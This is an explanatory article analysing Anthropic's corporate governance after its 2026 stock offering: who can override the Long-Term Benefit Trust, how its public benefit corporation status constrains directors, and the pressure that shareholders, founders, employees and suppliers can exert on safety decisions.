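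Anthropic presumably qualifies because the Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the vote, even though that vote fills a minority of the board. The status only makes the exemptions available, and Anthropic did not specify on the cover which, if any, it would use. It does have a nominating and governance committee, which the trustees must notify before they appoint a new trustee.

Anthropic may not need the exemption for the board as a whole. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all came from outside its management, and a fourth outsider in the trust's empty seat would probably give the board an independent majority. But if the company relies on the exemption, Nasdaq would not require that majority, and the trustees' choice of directors would largely determine whether the board had one.

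### The sale

On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed an offering of 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78 each. The SEC declared the registration statement effective the next day. The final offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November under the symbol ANT.

The underwriters also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares. This brought the offering to 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees and the selling stockholders the rest, according to Anthropic (2026). Buyers got about 6% of the company, which was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at the offering price.

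Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect any stockholder vote or director election, "regardless of how they vote". It also warned, in the draft that Reuters saw, that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. Investors still paid $5 a share more than the top of the range published two days before trading began. They may have discounted the shares for the lack of control, as Axios had suggested some would, but the price alone isn't enough to tell, because they weren't offered shares in the same company with ordinary voting rights.

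Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold 313 million Class N shares at the same price, for about $26 billion, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. Five of the buyers already supplied it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner pointed out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing, although this does not show that anyone has used those rights to pressure the company.

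## Whether public shareholders can undo the public benefit status or the trust

Public shareholders cannot end the public benefit status or the trust by themselves. The founders' Class F share has more votes than all the public shareholders combined, and the trust appoints most of the board. Some combination of the founders, the trust's directors and the employees could end either one, but the combination needed is different for each.

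### The directors' duty and who can enforce it

Delaware's statute gives a PBC's directors wide discretion in balancing the interests of stockholders, the people the company affects and its public benefit. It does not rank the three, and directors satisfy their duty to balance them if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and did not make one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

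Suppose Anthropic's safety staff advise holding back a model for six months. A board that reads the advice would easily meet this standard if it delayed the release, and in most cases it would also meet it if it released the model anyway. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch article, correctly describes PBC status as protecting directors from suits by angry investors when they put safety ahead of shareholder value. The standard is lenient enough that it also protects directors who put safety second.

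Only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over the balance. In an unlisted PBC, the plaintiffs must together own 2% of the shares. In a listed one, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, whereas 2% of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion. The listing therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue, and any fund of moderate size can now do it. Winning would still be hard, because the statute requires so little. Directors without a conflict of interest will also rarely owe damages for getting the balance wrong, so a successful plaintiff could usually get only a court order.

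Members of the public cannot sue over how the board balances competing interests. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because the public benefit would help them or the company's conduct affects them. Someone whose hospital lost its records in a cyberattack carried out with Claude might have an ordinary negligence claim, but could not ask a court to find that Anthropic's board had struck the wrong balance. The trust probably cannot bring such a suit either, since its single Class T share is far less than 2% of the stock and has no economic value, so it has to work through the directors it elects.

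### What it would take to end the PBC status

To stop being a PBC, Anthropic would have to amend its charter, and under Delaware law only the board can propose an amendment. The proposal then needs a majority of the outstanding votes, unless the charter requires more; until 2020 the statute required two-thirds. Anthropic could also merge into an ordinary corporation, which takes the same two approvals.

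With a full board, the trust's four directors could stop a proposal to drop the public benefit status from reaching the stockholders. If it did reach them, the founders could pass or defeat it with their 50.1%. Public shareholders who want the status removed would therefore need both groups to agree. Those who bought shares because of the mission couldn't prevent its removal if the board and the founders agreed to it, even if every public shareholder voted against it.

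Earlier listed PBCs are weak guides to how Anthropic's shareholders might act. Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, was already public when it became a PBC in 2021, with almost all votes cast in favour. Its stated benefits are to make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs. These rarely conflict with profit, so its investors gave up little. Anthropic's purpose could require it to withhold a product that customers want. Anthropic is also far bigger than Veeva, the next largest listed PBC in August 2026, which was worth about $40 billion.

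The online marketplace Etsy is a closer warning, although it was never a PBC. It went public in 2015 with a private certification as a socially responsible company, which it could keep only by becoming a PBC. In 2017 an activist fund criticized its spending, and the board replaced the chief executive. Later that year the new management, under pressure to cut costs, let the certification lapse without needing a shareholder vote. Etsy had no founders with a majority of the votes and no trust choosing its directors, so its board was directly exposed to shareholder pressure.

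### Who can override the trust now

Before the IPO, investors could override the trust, at least on paper. The vote needed to change the charter's provisions on the trust had risen to 85% of the voting stock in November 2025, and the Financial Times reported in 2026 that an override required 85% of the voting power. In Gioino's June interview with Fried, investors were still described as holding a "kill switch" that could end the trust and remove its directors.

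The founders' Class F share changed this. If the threshold is still 85% and that share counts towards it, public shareholders cannot reach it with their 49.9% of the votes. The founders could veto any override, but to pass one they would need about 70% of the Class A votes as well as their own.

Mowshowitz read the registration statement as giving the founders more than a veto. He says the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and he does not mention other investors. The employees' Class E shares fit this reading, since they carry a vote on only a few matters, including the override. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls these matters "specified protections".

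His one-line summary leaves the voting threshold unclear. Employees' votes might count toward a common total, or employees might have to consent separately. The difference matters to the trustees because a large block of other votes could outweigh the employees' opposition in a common total, but a separate vote would give employees a veto.

Public shareholders cannot override the trust alone under either version. They might manage it only if the rule ignored the Class F share and counted every share with a financial stake, which Mowshowitz's reading gives no reason to expect. Even then, the founders own about 10% of those shares, so reaching 85% of the total without them would take about 94% of the rest. Amazon or Google could block the attempt by refusing to join.

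Fried's argument that fear of investors will restrain the trustees therefore needs revising. The trustees may still hold back, but they now have to consider what the founders and staff would tolerate. That protects ordinary investors only when the founders agree with them.

### The trust's fourth seat

The trust can freely choose only three of its four directors. When it picks the fourth, known as the designated director, or removes that person without cause, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and send it to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网. This rule doesn't apply to removal for misconduct.

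Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reported that Anthropic put her there by using its exemption as a "controlled company". Reuters attributed the exemption to the trust's power over the board, not to the founders' votes. Amodei therefore has a say in whether the trust can fill the seat its majority depends on.

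If the committee objects and the employees back it, the trust can freely choose only three directors, the same number that the founders can elect. The board gave the employees no final say over those three. A trust that wanted to replace all four directors at once would therefore quickly replace three but might get stuck on the fourth, which it would need for a majority.

### An activist fund

A fund with a $20 billion stake that wanted Anthropic to spend less on safety research and release its models sooner would lose any general vote the founders contested. It could sue the directors for neglecting stockholders' financial interests, but it would have to show that they were uninformed, conflicted, or acting beyond the bounds of sound judgment. An investor's preference for more profit would fall far short of showing that.

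A fund could also try to enforce the trust agreement against the trustees. Under the 2023 terms, a fund that bought its shares at the IPO would first have to hold them long enough to qualify, and then show that the trustees had broken the agreement.

The fund's best hope is to persuade the founders. If they agreed, the fund would no longer have to win a vote, and only the trust's directors could refuse. But those directors could block only decisions that reach the board. Popular AI noted that Anthropic told investors the trust and its trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. Managers could trim a safety team's computing budget, for example, without any director voting on it.

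### A hostile bid

A bidder who bought every Class A share on the market and Amazon's and Google's stakes would still hold at most 49.9% of the general vote. A merger needs approval from the board and from a majority of the votes, so the founders and the trust's directors can each block one.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company that is up for sale must generally seek the best price. A PBC's directors must also weigh its public benefit, so they have a better legal basis for turning down a high offer from a buyer they would not trust with the models.

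Anthropic also planned for the founders' departure. KSL reported that once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. This is a staggered board, an old takeover defence that most large American companies have abandoned this century because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. With seven seats, a buyer who won every contest at one annual meeting would gain two or three, and would need a second meeting to reach a majority.

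That delay would matter most if the trust had also lost its Class T share, and with it the power to choose a majority of the board. Anthropic provided for this as well, by requiring directors to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" even if someone not bound by the mission acquired the share. The directors would owe the same lenient balancing duty as before, but someone other than the trust would choose the majority of them.

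### A dispute between founders and trustees

This is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose the four trust-elected directors want to delay a powerful model and the other three want to release it. The four win the vote. They could also dismiss the chief executive, and the founders could not use their 50.1% to remove them. (This assumes that the trust has filled all its seats. In late October one was still vacant, and three directors cannot outvote three others.)

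The outcome would then depend largely on the staff. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated Altman, and the safety-minded directors lost their seats. Fried told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it".

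OpenAI's employees won without having a vote, but Anthropic's can vote on the override and, if the nominating committee objects, on the designated director. They might well side with the trustees, since many joined Anthropic because of its stance on safety. But they own stock in the company, and most were hired by the managers whose decision the trustees would be challenging. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a company divided between effective altruists and people hoping to profit from the IPO, and a bitter split with the safety movement that helped create it. The trust can rely on employees to protect it only if the first group stays large.

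### Pressure that needs no vote

Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, far more than it raised. Zinner found that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the public and private sales, and that $70.7 billion of the commitments would fall due in the year after 30 September. The proceeds cover that year, but Anthropic will have to meet the rest from revenue, loans or more stock. A low share price makes issuing stock expensive, so directors have to consider the price even if they never fear losing an election.

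The share price also affects the company's charitable plans. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which is separate from the trust and can give to charities or help people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs. At $83 a share, they were worth about $70 billion. A lower price would leave the fund with less to give, so even a director who cared only about the public would have some reason to worry about the stock.

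Suppliers can pressure Anthropic through contracts. According to Rijo, Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Broadcom's $42 billion of notes, which fund Anthropic's chip rent, charge 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety, its revenue could fall short of a target just when it needed the funding, while its debt kept growing. Google bought $10 billion of stock alongside the IPO, which turned some of its conditional funding into cash. According to Zinner, $10 billion was still available from Google.

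Investors who buy shares can also sue under federal securities law over misleading statements in a prospectus. They don't need to own $2 million of stock, and being a PBC is no defence. If Anthropic promised to withhold dangerous models but released one, and its shares fell after an accident, investors could claim that it had misled them. The threat of such suits encourages a company to keep its promises, but also to make vaguer ones. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the filing as giving the company "wiggle room", and Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

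Anthropic has warned investors that the structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. This warning makes a decision to put safety ahead of profit easier to defend in court, because shareholders would have difficulty arguing that they weren't told of the risk.

### The criticism of the trust, and its record so far

Four days before the public filing, the Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz ran in German criticised the trust as opaque, with enormous influence and undisclosed terms. Anthropic later disclosed the terms by publishing the trust agreement, but how the trustees reach their decisions is still private. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a promised annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust. Publishing a report every year goes beyond Delaware law, which requires a PBC to report only to its stockholders, and only every two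 years. However, the report is Anthropic's assessment of its own progress.

Mowshowitz's complaint that the trust is a good-governance body and not a safety body also applies to the directors. Reuters listed Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, and Liddell, a former finance chief, as members of the board's safety and risk committee. In their favour, neither depends on Anthropic for his career, and Narasimhan's industry has long experience of holding products back until they pass safety tests. But to overrule management on a technical question, they would need advice from specialists, and most people who know Anthropic's models well work for Anthropic.

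The founders probably protect the mission better than the trust does against an activist fund or a hostile bidder, but their share also protects any decision they make to put growth first. Mowshowitz picked out two relevant passages of the filing. In one, Anthropic says its core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. In the other, it says it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. If Anthropic compromises its mission, it will more likely be because the founders decide that competition leaves them no choice than because shareholders outvote them. Only the trust has the formal power to object to such a decision by the founders.

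Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, has long been sceptical of leaving such choices to corporate leaders. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, his 2020 paper with Lucian Bebchuk, argues that they have little incentive to help other groups at shareholders' expense. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, he and Frazier (2026) discussed Anthropic's filing, including what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The trust addresses part of his 2020 objection, since trustees own no stock and do not face election by stockholders. The objection is harder to address for the founders, who own a great deal of stock, although each has pledged to give most of it away.

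There is little evidence of the trust using its power, though it has chosen directors and its trustees advise management. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The trustees reportedly had a part in the decision to limit the release of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. That suggests management listens to them, but a cautious management might have limited the release anyway.

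In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. The policy containing that commitment required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy. The trust did not yet have a majority on the board and had probably chosen three of the six directors. The consultation requirement does not show what the trustees advised, so they may have agreed with the change, or the company may have overridden their advice. A decision that the trust's directors carried despite the founders' opposition would be much better evidence of the trust's strength, but no such decision is publicly known.
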